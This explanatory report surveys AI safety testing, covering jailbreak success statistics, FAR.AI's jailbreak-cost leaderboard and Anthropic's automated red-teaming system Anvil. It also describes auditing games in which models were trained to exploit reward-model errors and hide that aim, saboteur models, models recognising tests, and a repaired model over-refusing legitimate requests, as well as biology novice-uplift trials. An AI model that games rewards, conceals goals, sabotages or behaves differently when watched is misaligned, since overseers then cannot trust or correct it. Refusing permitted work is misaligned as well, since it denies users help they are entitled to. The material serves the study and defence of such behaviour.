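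Getting past the filters doesn't always give an attacker the model's full ability. Cunningham and colleagues tested two types of attack on a difficult science test where Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%. Its score fell to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. The difference worried them because it suggests that someone could find an attack that degrades the answers less. Finding out whether the remaining help would make a novice more dangerous requires trials with people.

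Measuring a classifier's accuracy does not reveal whether it is switched on in practice. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reported that Anthropic had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months while its bioweapon classifiers were off.

### From one attempt to many

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, publishes the chance that a single attempt will break a model's safeguards. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the figure for help with chemical weapons at 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Both sound low, but as with GPT-Red's 0.05% success rate, repeated attempts add up. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and no attempt affects another, then:

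chance of at least one break in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A 5.7% success rate per attempt becomes about a 44% chance of at least one success over ten attempts, and 99.7% over a hundred. For a 1.4% rate, the chances are about 13% and 76%. The better safeguards remain better, but they mostly just delay someone with unlimited attempts.

Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. Someone who repeats an idea that the model has already refused may well fail again, so ten attempts can have little more chance of success than one. Someone who learns from each refusal may do better than the formula predicts. Attackers also differ greatly in skill. In Hazard Hunt, a Gray Swan contest held in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 people succeeded at least once, and they averaged 133 breaks each. If everyone had made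 the average number of attempts, which was more than 1,200, with a 2.8% chance each time, almost all of them would have succeeded at least once. Many of those who never succeeded may have given up after a few messages, but differences in skill probably explain much of the gap. The chance of a break per attempt is therefore an average over very different people, and the skilled ones are the greatest concern for a developer.

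Under the same formula, account bans can lower an attacker's chance of success by limiting the number of attempts. If a company bans an attacker after two attempts, safeguards that fail 5.7% of the time give that person about an 11% chance of succeeding at least once, which is lower than the 13% chance for someone who gets ten attempts at the safeguards that fail 1.4% of the time.

Bans work only if Anthropic notices attempted misuse and the attacker can't return under another name. The safeguards plan that Anthropic published in May 2025 adds to the classifiers access controls, later review of conversations, intelligence about attackers and rapid fixes for newly discovered jailbreaks. Determined users do try to return, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors* describes covert accounts that used US proxies to evade identification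 and regional blocks while seeking help to engineer deadlier viruses.

### The price of a reliable break

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, measures safeguards by the cost of finding a jailbreak that works reliably. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak components, mostly from public sources, that can form more than 100 million combinations. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 assembled by experts on four leading models. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

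| Model (July 2026) | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

A success rate per attempt doesn't distinguish a lucky answer from a method that an attacker can reuse. FAR.AI's cost figure covers the search for a reusable method, including failed attempts, and can be compared with what a given attacker could afford. Almost anyone could spend $58, so safeguards that can be broken for that amount stop only casual misuse. Developers can also use the figure to measure improvements, since a fix that raises the cost tenfold may exclude many attackers even if the safeguards can still be broken.

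The dollar figures depend on FAR.AI's toolkit. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the organisation's announcement, explains that they measure how hard an attack is to find, not its market price. The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound from a search that found nothing. Timm and colleagues also left out the often more powerful methods that adapt an attack to the target's responses. Failing the test is clear evidence of weak safeguards, but a better attacker could still break a model that passes.

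An attacker can also choose which model to target. If two of the four models resist attack and one of the others costs $58 to break, the strong safeguards protect the public only to the extent that the weaker model is less capable or its developer catches the attacker. FAR.AI has therefore proposed a minimum standard for all frontier models, based on defences that some developers already use.

Percentages and prices do not measure how much harm a jailbreak could do. In 2026, Anthropic drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks while working on the cybersecurity filters of Claude Fable 5. It also published lists of what those filters are and are not meant to block, which help testers tell whether a filter failed or allowed something on purpose.

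Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one. Gleave heads FAR.AI.

### Anvil

In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of finding more substantial jailbreaks than all its bounty participants combined. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company expected it might have to stop attackers more sophisticated than those it could simulate with a bounty programme. It met the goal in October with an automated system called Anvil, and published details of the system in November.

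凤凰网's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news article based on Anthropic's technical post, reports that Anvil runs many Claude sessions in parallel, each of which adjusts its approach to the target's replies. OpenAI trained GPT-Red specifically to attack, whereas Anvil relies mainly on Claude's general abilities.

Human testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks attacking Anthropic's biology filters. They found a severe jailbreak for only one of eight questions and weaker ones for three others. Anvil attacked three generations of the filters with the same eight questions, and each search took one to two days. It found a more severe jailbreak than the humans had in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched them in the other. The humans' poor results therefore reflected their own limits more than the filters' strength, which is a reason to be cautious in interpreting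 every failed attack in the earlier bounty programmes.

Even so, testing with Anvil alone would have missed a third of the attack strategies Anthropic identified. Anthropic sorted samples of the humans' and Anvil's attacks into 54 strategies, of which both had used 30, only humans had used 18 and only Anvil had used 6.

In the cybersecurity tests, outside experts tried 22 combinations of task and model and reported success on 11. Anthropic rejected nine of these because the experts had used another model, with weaker safeguards or none, for part of the work. Anvil succeeded on all 24 combinations under the stricter rule that the guarded model must perform every step, and it needed between half an hour and three and a half hours to find its first break. The rule makes sense for testing one company's filters, but criminals can also divide work between models, and FAR.AI's results suggest that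 they would have little trouble finding one with weaker safeguards.

The safeguards did slow Anvil down. Most of the cyber tasks took 100 to 1,000 messages with the safeguards off and 1,000 to 10,000 with them on, an increase of up to 28 times. Like FAR.AI's dollar figures, these message counts measure how much effort an attack takes.

Anthropic then used Anvil to check its repairs to a filter that protects Claude's hidden reasoning, which the model produces before it answers and users are not meant to see. For Claude Opus 5.5, the number of requests Anvil needed before half its sessions obtained a substantial leak rose from 2,631 with an early version of the filter to 9,003 with the current one. When Anthropic replayed a fixed set of old attacks, the share that got through fell from 31.5% to 0.4%. An attacker who adapted could still succeed with about three times as many requests, so the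 replayed attacks alone could have made the problem look closer to solved than it was.

Success rates also fell in real traffic, from 18.6% to 8.1% for Claude Opus 5 and from 33.8% to zero for Claude Fable 5.1. Few red-team results come with such evidence from outside the test. Anthropic made other improvements during the same period, so it could not attribute the whole decline to Anvil.

Outsiders could not easily use the public version of Claude in the same way. The attacking model's safeguards, when Anthropic turned them on, blocked 97% of its sessions, most at the first request. An attacker could use an open-weight model instead, though Anvil's results depended heavily on how capable the underlying model was.

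### An agent that repairs another model

Anvil finds weaknesses and measures repairs. In a November 2026 experiment inspired by Anvil, Skye and Eam had an AI agent repair the version of Gemma 4 12B whose refusals someone had removed.

For each attempt, the agent wrote example conversations and trained a fresh copy of the stripped model on them, so it had to improve its examples rather than keep training the same copy. The score combined five measures of how well the model avoided giving harmful help and gave useful help within the permitted limits. Skye and Eam also disqualified any attempt that raised the refusal rate for legitimate requests by more than five percentage points.

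The agent could reuse the 338 development questions freely, so a good score on them might have shown only that it had learned to do well on those particular questions. The 337 held-out questions were a check on this. Another AI model judged each answer three times.

| Results on the held-out questions | Official Gemma | Stripped version | Repaired version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judgments that the model gave harmful help | 26 of 663 | 470 of 663 | 1 of 663 |
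| Judgments that the model refused a legitimate request | 8 of 348 | 0 of 348 | 25 of 348 |
| Combined score | 79.5 | 45.5 | 93.3 |

The repaired model gave less harmful help than Google's official release. But it refused about 7% of legitimate requests, three times the official model's rate and more than the five-point limit allowed. The combined score still rose to 93.3, so Skye and Eam were right to set a separate limit on false refusals.

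The held-out questions were new to the agent but came from the same two published collections as the development questions. Nobody tried to jailbreak the repaired model. Skye and Eam recommend testing future repairs on unfamiliar kinds of scenario and having people review the results. If a model is open-weight, anyone who downloads the repaired version can also try to strip its refusals again.

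## An auditing game with a hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an exercise in which a red team trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and four blue teams tried to work out what the aim was. These blue teams investigated the model itself, unlike those that build misuse filters to protect a model from its users. Anthropic calls the exercise an auditing game. It is practice for alignment audits, which systematically investigate whether a model has objectives its developers did not intend. Most safety testing checks only whether a model ever behaves badly, so it could pass a model that behaves well for the wrong reasons.

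### The planted aim

Chatbots like Claude learn partly from a reward model, a second AI model that developers train to score answers as a human would. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot that learned what those mistakes were could earn high scores for answers nobody wanted.

Anthropic's red team built such a chatbot from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The team made up 52 mistakes that reward models might make, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate, and trained Claude on documents that presented them as real. It then trained the model to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, and new ones that the researchers introduced during testing. These behaviours were linked only by the model's belief that reward models rated them highly, so the red team concluded that it had acquired a general aim of doing whatever would score well. At first the model readily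 admitted this, and the red team had to train it not to. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger said in VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* that the project took several months.

### What each team could see

The blue teams knew that something was wrong with the model, but not what. After a period of open investigation, the red team showed them one of the 52 behaviours. The blue teams then had to explain its cause and list all the model's other behaviours with the same cause. Samuel Marks, one of the lead researchers, told VentureBeat that human teams spend "a few days" on audits like these.

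Three teams received a sample of the model's training data and its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers. According to one reader's notes on the paper *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, two of the teams could also use sparse autoencoders. These split a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) into "features" that people can often match to a concept.

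| Blue team | Weights and training data | Sparse autoencoders | Found the aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | No | No |

Auditors found many clues by talking to the model. It put chocolate in a sushi recipe, with the vague explanation that this added depth of flavour. When auditors asked it to rate its personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. Some auditors started its reply for it with text phrased as private planning, and the model sometimes continued with a reminder not to mention reward models.

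The winning teams succeeded by finding the small set of training documents about reward models' mistakes. They could then read the list of 52 mistakes, or ask the model directly for everything it knew about them. One researcher on the fastest team found the documents in 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", saw which features became active, and looked up the training examples that activated those features most.

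An ordinary search of the training data for text similar in meaning to the same sentence found the documents as easily as this method, which Anthropic had first thought was extracting knowledge the model was hiding. The autoencoders were more useful for investigating an odd answer, such as a recipe for a chocolate omelette. Searching the data for a chocolate omelette only turns up other recipes, but the features active while the model wrote its recipe included some about reward models' mistakes. The researchers turned those features on and off and confirmed that the features caused the model to add the chocolate.

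Team 4 had neither the weights nor the data, so its failure alone doesn't show which of them mattered more. How the other teams succeeded suggests that the data did. Anthropic considers the data crucial, but advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams.

A later experiment also suggests that a model's answers alone may not be enough to reveal a hidden objective. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. Two ways of prompting the original model had produced information about reward models in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, but both produced almost none on the replica. However, one internal feature became active both when the replica exploited a reward model's mistakes and when it processed the documents describing those mistakes. The researchers did not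 run an auditing game, so they don't know whether this feature would have led auditors to the objective.

### Why plant a fault?

When an ordinary audit finds nothing, nobody can check whether there was anything to find. An auditing game plants a known fault so that we can check whether auditors find it. Suppose a publisher adds 50 misprints to a manuscript before sending it to a proofreader, who finds 40 of them. The proofreader has probably missed about a fifth of the genuine misprints too, if those are no harder to spot. Likewise, how well auditors do in the game indicates how well they would find genuine faults only if those are no harder to find than the planted one.

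Human auditors can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and there are too few experts to give statistically meaningful results. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes AI agents that avoid both problems, since researchers can start any number of them from the same state and compare how they perform with different tools.

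### Automated auditors

Anthropic gave the original game to an agent that could chat with the model, analyse its training data and examine its activations. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It often stuck to an early idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Both figures may be too high, because Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent.

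One of two other agents held hundreds of conversations with models that had planted behaviours and uncovered seven of the ten behaviours, though a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it collected. The other had the much easier task of writing tests for behaviours that researchers had named in advance, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it.

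A single game with one hidden objective is a narrow basis for judging an auditing method. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore released 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter every user, for example, while others invent citations or subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, then made ten guesses. The researchers counted a run as a success if any guess was right. This criterion is generous, because an auditor with ten guesses about a real model would still have to find out which to believe.

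| Tools the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---:|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus reports from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that wrote varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |

Access to the model's internals helped less than the original game might suggest. It sometimes made a large difference, as when sparse autoencoders raised the agent's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs on a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation. But the three best tools overall used only the model's output. The honesty tool hurt the agent's performance because the altered models often made false confessions, which the agent wasted time on. Agents also made poor use of good tools. When they could have the target continue a text but had to write that text without a helper model, they never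 tried it in two-thirds of runs.

Access to training data may explain much of the difference from the original game. The winning human teams had used the data to find the answer, but none of the AuditBench tools could search it. The best AuditBench tool worked mainly on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, where its success rate reached 87%. Having a model continue a text probably brings out material resembling those documents. The hardest models had learned from example conversations and had been trained more effectively not to confess. The average success rate across tools on these models was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points.

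An auditor may miss a planted behaviour because the model seldom shows it, which is hardly the auditor's fault. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that all 56 models showed their planted behaviour more than the original Llama did. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) set a stricter standard for 13 AuditBench models, which it compared with the smaller Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and at a rate at least 20 percentage points above Qwen's. Only seven of the 13 passed. An auditor may also find a genuine fault that nobody planted and get no credit for it.

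Better tools have since raised some of the scores. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), an agent using an improved way of steering models towards honesty found 83% to 91% of the behaviours in AuditBench's document-trained models, compared with 42% to 44% without steering. The approach can therefore work better than the first honesty tool's failure suggested, although these were the easier models.

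Anthropic also returned to its original game in 2026 with a tool that translates activations into sentences. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* notes that earlier tools worked by helping the auditor trace odd behaviour back to the training data. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, puts the new tool's success rate at 12% to 15%, four to five times that of the methods Anthropic compared it with. That is still low, but a method that finds the aim in the model itself would be valuable where no documents reveal it.

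### From the game to a real audit

A real case may have no such documents. An unwanted aim could develop gradually throughout training, and Anthropic warns that auditors can't expect a small part of the data to explain it. Sheshadri and colleagues add that the narrow training used to plant a behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of the model's internals, which may make planted faults easier to find than natural ones. The success rates above are therefore more likely to overstate than understate how well the same auditors would do on a real fault.

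The human teams also knew that there was something to find, and eventually saw an example of it. A real auditor has to decide when to stop looking, and may wrongly flag a harmless model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, included harmless models to test for such false alarms. They prepared five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and trained three of them to sabotage Anthropic's work. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, using the same settings as in Anthropic's pre-release audits. A researcher who normally takes part in those audits then had two hours to judge the five models.

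The researcher classified all five variants correctly and was more than 97% confident in identifying the saboteurs. The agent's own summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but this evidence was lost when it averaged results across thousands of conversations, because even the innocent variants often behaved erratically. This game is the closest of these to a real audit, but it was easy in an important respect because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage.

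Marks told VentureBeat that if the best auditors looked for a hidden goal and found none, this would "provide some assurance". How much depends on how often they find a goal that is there. If *p* is the chance of a hidden aim before the audit, *d* is the chance that the audit would find it, and the auditors never raise a false alarm, then:

chance of a hidden aim after a clean audit = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*)

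If the chance that a model has a hidden aim is 10% before the audit, a clean result from auditors who find 90% of hidden aims lowers it to about 1%. With the 42% success rate of Anthropic's pooled agents, it falls only to 6%, and with the 22% average on AuditBench's hardest models, to 8%. Nobody knows the detection rate *d* for a new frontier model.

Claude 3.5 Haiku was also much weaker than today's frontier models. Auditing agents improve as models do, so greater capability doesn't necessarily favour the model under investigation. But the blue team did worse in a later game on deliberate underperformance, described in *Auditing games for sandbagging*. In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

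A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which would make an audit a poor guide to how it will behave in use. Anthropic looks for signs of this recognition in its models' activations. In 43% of audit conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, it found that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction, so these percentages can't be used to correct an audit's results.

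One remedy is to make tests more like ordinary use. Dubach reports that the tool for translating activations found signs of test recognition in 26% of transcripts from a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations on Claude.ai. In March 2026, Anthropic published a measure of how hard its coding audits are to distinguish from real use, and used it to study whether giving the auditing agent resources from real deployments makes the audits more convincing.

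## Trials of whether AI helps novices with biology

By 2025, AI models could answer some biology questions better than most biologists. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to a METR (2026) essay by a researcher who helped run the largest laboratory trial so far. Developers built filters against biological misuse partly because they feared that such a model could help an untrained person make a weapon. But a test of the model's knowledge doesn't show whether it could, because a novice may misunderstand the model's advice or lack the practical skills to follow it.

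### From written tests to the laboratory

Written tests, or benchmarks, measure the model alone. Specialists who question a model, as OpenAI's weapons testers did with GPT-4, can also judge whether its answers would be useful in practice, but not how well a beginner could use them.

In planning exercises, people with and without access to a model write plans, which experts grade. Controlled trials at a computer use tasks with known answers and randomly assign people to work with or without the model, so the groups should otherwise be alike. In controlled laboratory trials, participants have to produce something physical, such as living cells, that an instrument can check.

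An attacker would have to do more than any of these exercises requires. Even laboratory trials give participants their materials, while an attacker would have to obtain them, sometimes from suppliers who screen orders for dangerous DNA.

### RAND's planning exercise

In a 2023 RAND study, Mouton, Lucas and Guest compared 12 teams of three researchers, called red cells, who played terrorists planning a biological attack (*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, 2024). Each cell had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan for one of four invented scenarios, such as one about a doomsday cult. In each scenario, one cell had only the internet, and two others each also had one of two AI models available that summer.

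Four experts in biology and four in security graded the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They met to discuss their disagreements, then graded again. Mouton and colleagues combined the two kinds of grade:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

With this formula, a high grade for one half can't make up for a very low grade for the other. Two grades of 3 give a viability of 3, but a 5 and a 1 give only 2.2.

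Plans written with a model averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for plans written without one. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

Twelve teams are too few to estimate a model's effect precisely. The published scores give a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they could have detected a difference of about one point, and that detecting a difference of 0.22 points would take ten times as many teams.

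A team's members seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. RAND added a team of specialists in getting past AI safeguards, whose plan received the highest score, 5.24, mainly because the team read the scientific literature carefully. This score may be too high, because the graders did not discuss the plan, and discussion lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Two further teams had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or AI. Both had a model, but they came last and third from last.

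One of the models refused so many questions that its users went back to Google. The exercise therefore tested the models' safeguards as well as their knowledge, and someone using a model without safeguards might have done better. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) warned against treating this and another early null result as conclusive. RAND's result is reasonable evidence that the chatbots of 2023, in the form available to ordinary users, did not transform attack planning. It provides little evidence about later models and none about laboratory work.

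### Trials at a computer

In January 2024, OpenAI reported a larger trial of GPT-4 with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Some participants used a research version that refused fewer requests. On a ten-point scale, the model raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant. If the difference between the two gains was real, the model helped the experts more than the students.

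Later models produced clearer effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a science background alternated between using several frontier models and using the internet alone. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one coding task under one of the two conditions. Participants with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

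According to the blog post *Novice Uplift?*, accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, which is less alarming than the ratio sounds because novices with models still got most answers wrong. But they beat experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so their scores may understate what they could do.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, so the novices did not get the full benefit of the models' abilities. Even so, it is fairly easy for a novice to benefit from a model in a computer trial, because if the model produces the right answer, the novice only has to recognise it and copy it down.

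Anthropic has also run trials of its own models. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 showed notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons. They add that earlier uplift studies sometimes had only 8 to 10 participants. In 2026, Anthropic tested 33 PhD-level biologists on planning tasks. Those with its models averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, though no plan was fully viable. A developer has little reason to exaggerate such results, since they count against releasing its own product.

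### The Active Site trial

The first test of novices in a real laboratory was a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025). Employees with no laboratory experience attempted a short, routine procedure with bacteria, some with a reasoning model and some with only the internet. The pilot had just ten participants, and the difference between the groups was not significant.

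Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates the use of AI in biology, then ran a much larger trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Half came from biological sciences, so not all were new to the subject. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone.

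The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Everyone received safety training and four hours of instruction in using AI. After that, staff told participants what to achieve but not how. Participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology, so the trial measured what the models could contribute once someone had bypassed them. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

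The tasks used harmless materials to imitate the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The primary outcome, registered in advance, was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The secondary outcomes were success on the individual tasks. The last column of the table divides the success rate with models by the rate without them, so a number above 1 means that participants with models succeeded more often.

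| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
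| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, though the one for growing cells comes close. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without, a significant difference. People with models also succeeded at this task about six days earlier. However, Hong and colleagues tested several outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, which makes a significant result by chance more likely.

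The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. The completion rate was higher in the group with models for 21 of the steps. This suggests that the models helped people start the tasks and get further, even if few finished within eight weeks.

Between the second week and the last, participants with access to AI models became less confident that the models were helping, while those without access became more confident that AI would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most useful resource.

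### How much nine successes can tell us

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, of whom 4 were among the 77 with models and 5 were among the 76 without. If one more person had succeeded with a model and one fewer without, the main result would have favoured AI, at 6.5% with models and 5.3% without.

A standard error shows roughly how far chance could move the difference between two success rates. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates and *n*₁ and *n*₂ the sizes of the groups, then:

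standard error = √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

In the group given AI models, 4 of 77 people succeeded, compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group, a difference of −1.4 percentage points. The standard error of this difference is 3.8 points, so a range of about two standard errors either side runs from −9 to +6. Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small numbers and calculated an interval from −9.9 to +6.9. A true gain of 6.9 points would more than double the internet group's success rate, but the data are also consistent with the models considerably reducing people's chances of success.

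"No significant difference" therefore means that the measured effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Five people in the internet group succeeded, so the benefit would have been significant in the researchers' test only if at least 13 of the 77 people with models had succeeded, a rate more than two and a half times the internet group's.

Fewer participants succeeded than the researchers had expected, which made the trial less likely to detect an effect. They had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core tasks, a difference that a trial of this size had a 90% chance of detecting. If the models had in fact doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from the observed 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If the models had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%.

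The trial is more informative about very large effects. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the result, as described in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecasts were 12% success without models and 27% with them, a gain well outside the trial's interval. The virologists were the furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%.

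Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 86% probability of some benefit. This estimate is a better guide to the likely effect than the primary outcome because it uses far more successes. But the researchers devised the analysis after the trial, and the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect. AI most plausibly gave a modest benefit. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* likewise describes a positive trend that was not statistically significant.

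### Unskilled hands or bad advice?

One explanation for the gap between benchmark and laboratory results is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. On this view, benchmarks overstate the danger because a model that can answer every question about cells still can't give a beginner steady hands or the ability to recognize an unhealthy culture. The Los Alamos researchers think the main barrier for an untrained person is often skill rather than knowledge. The popularity of YouTube in the Active Site trial fits this explanation, since a video shows movements that text can only describe.

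Growing cells was one of the easier tasks, though the researchers had expected it to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. More than half the internet group managed it without a teacher.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on a part of the DNA task that needs no manual skill, choosing the right pieces from a list. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 people with models whom Hong and colleagues had counted as choosing correctly had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt, including all 12 who completed the task. The success rate at the bench may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than the 21% (12 of 56) that had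 made bench work look like the main obstacle.

The models often gave wrong advice about this choice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so a new trial might find more uplift. Their 41% figure is probably too high for novices in general, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at the rest of the work. The internet group, which had no help from models, did slightly better on the whole DNA task. Still, the reanalysis shows that a lack of manual skill was not the only reason for failure, and developers can correct bad advice by training better models.

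*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), another SecureBio article, argues that the simplest routes to misuse require only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals rely too much on attackers' inexperience. It draws on its contributors' roughly 60 years of combined laboratory work, not on a trial.

A model that gets better at answering questions may still give poor advice on a whole project. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that models had improved at answering biology questions, but the ones it tested still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish.

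### The people the trials leave out

Critics of the null results also object to the choice of participants. Four hours is little training in how to use AI, and 40% of the Active Site participants with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a problem. An attacker with months to prepare might learn to use the models much better. Participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, but this is weak evidence against the objection, because people who were struggling may have asked more questions.

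The Active Site trial tested whether AI could enable novices to do basic laboratory work. A more serious gap is that it did not test whether AI could help trained biologists, alone or in a team, do something they could not do before. Skilled people are fewer than novices, but they need less help and can recognise a wrong answer. OpenAI's 2024 trial and Anthropic's 2026 trial both suggest that experts gain from AI when planning. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which Anthropic found scientists using Claude for worrying biological research.

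METR expects trials with expert teams to be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and there is no agreed way to score success at research nobody has done before. The work would also need closer supervision, because the participants might discover something dangerous.

AI agents could make expertise less important for work done at a computer. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents built on seven models could operate specialised software that normally requires expertise. Many of the models chose the right software for a stated purpose about 80% of the time. They did worse when they had to infer the purpose from a realistic scenario, and they were unreliable at running the software. A user whose agent could run the software reliably would not need to learn it, but would still have to do any laboratory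 work.

### Trials that finish after the models have changed

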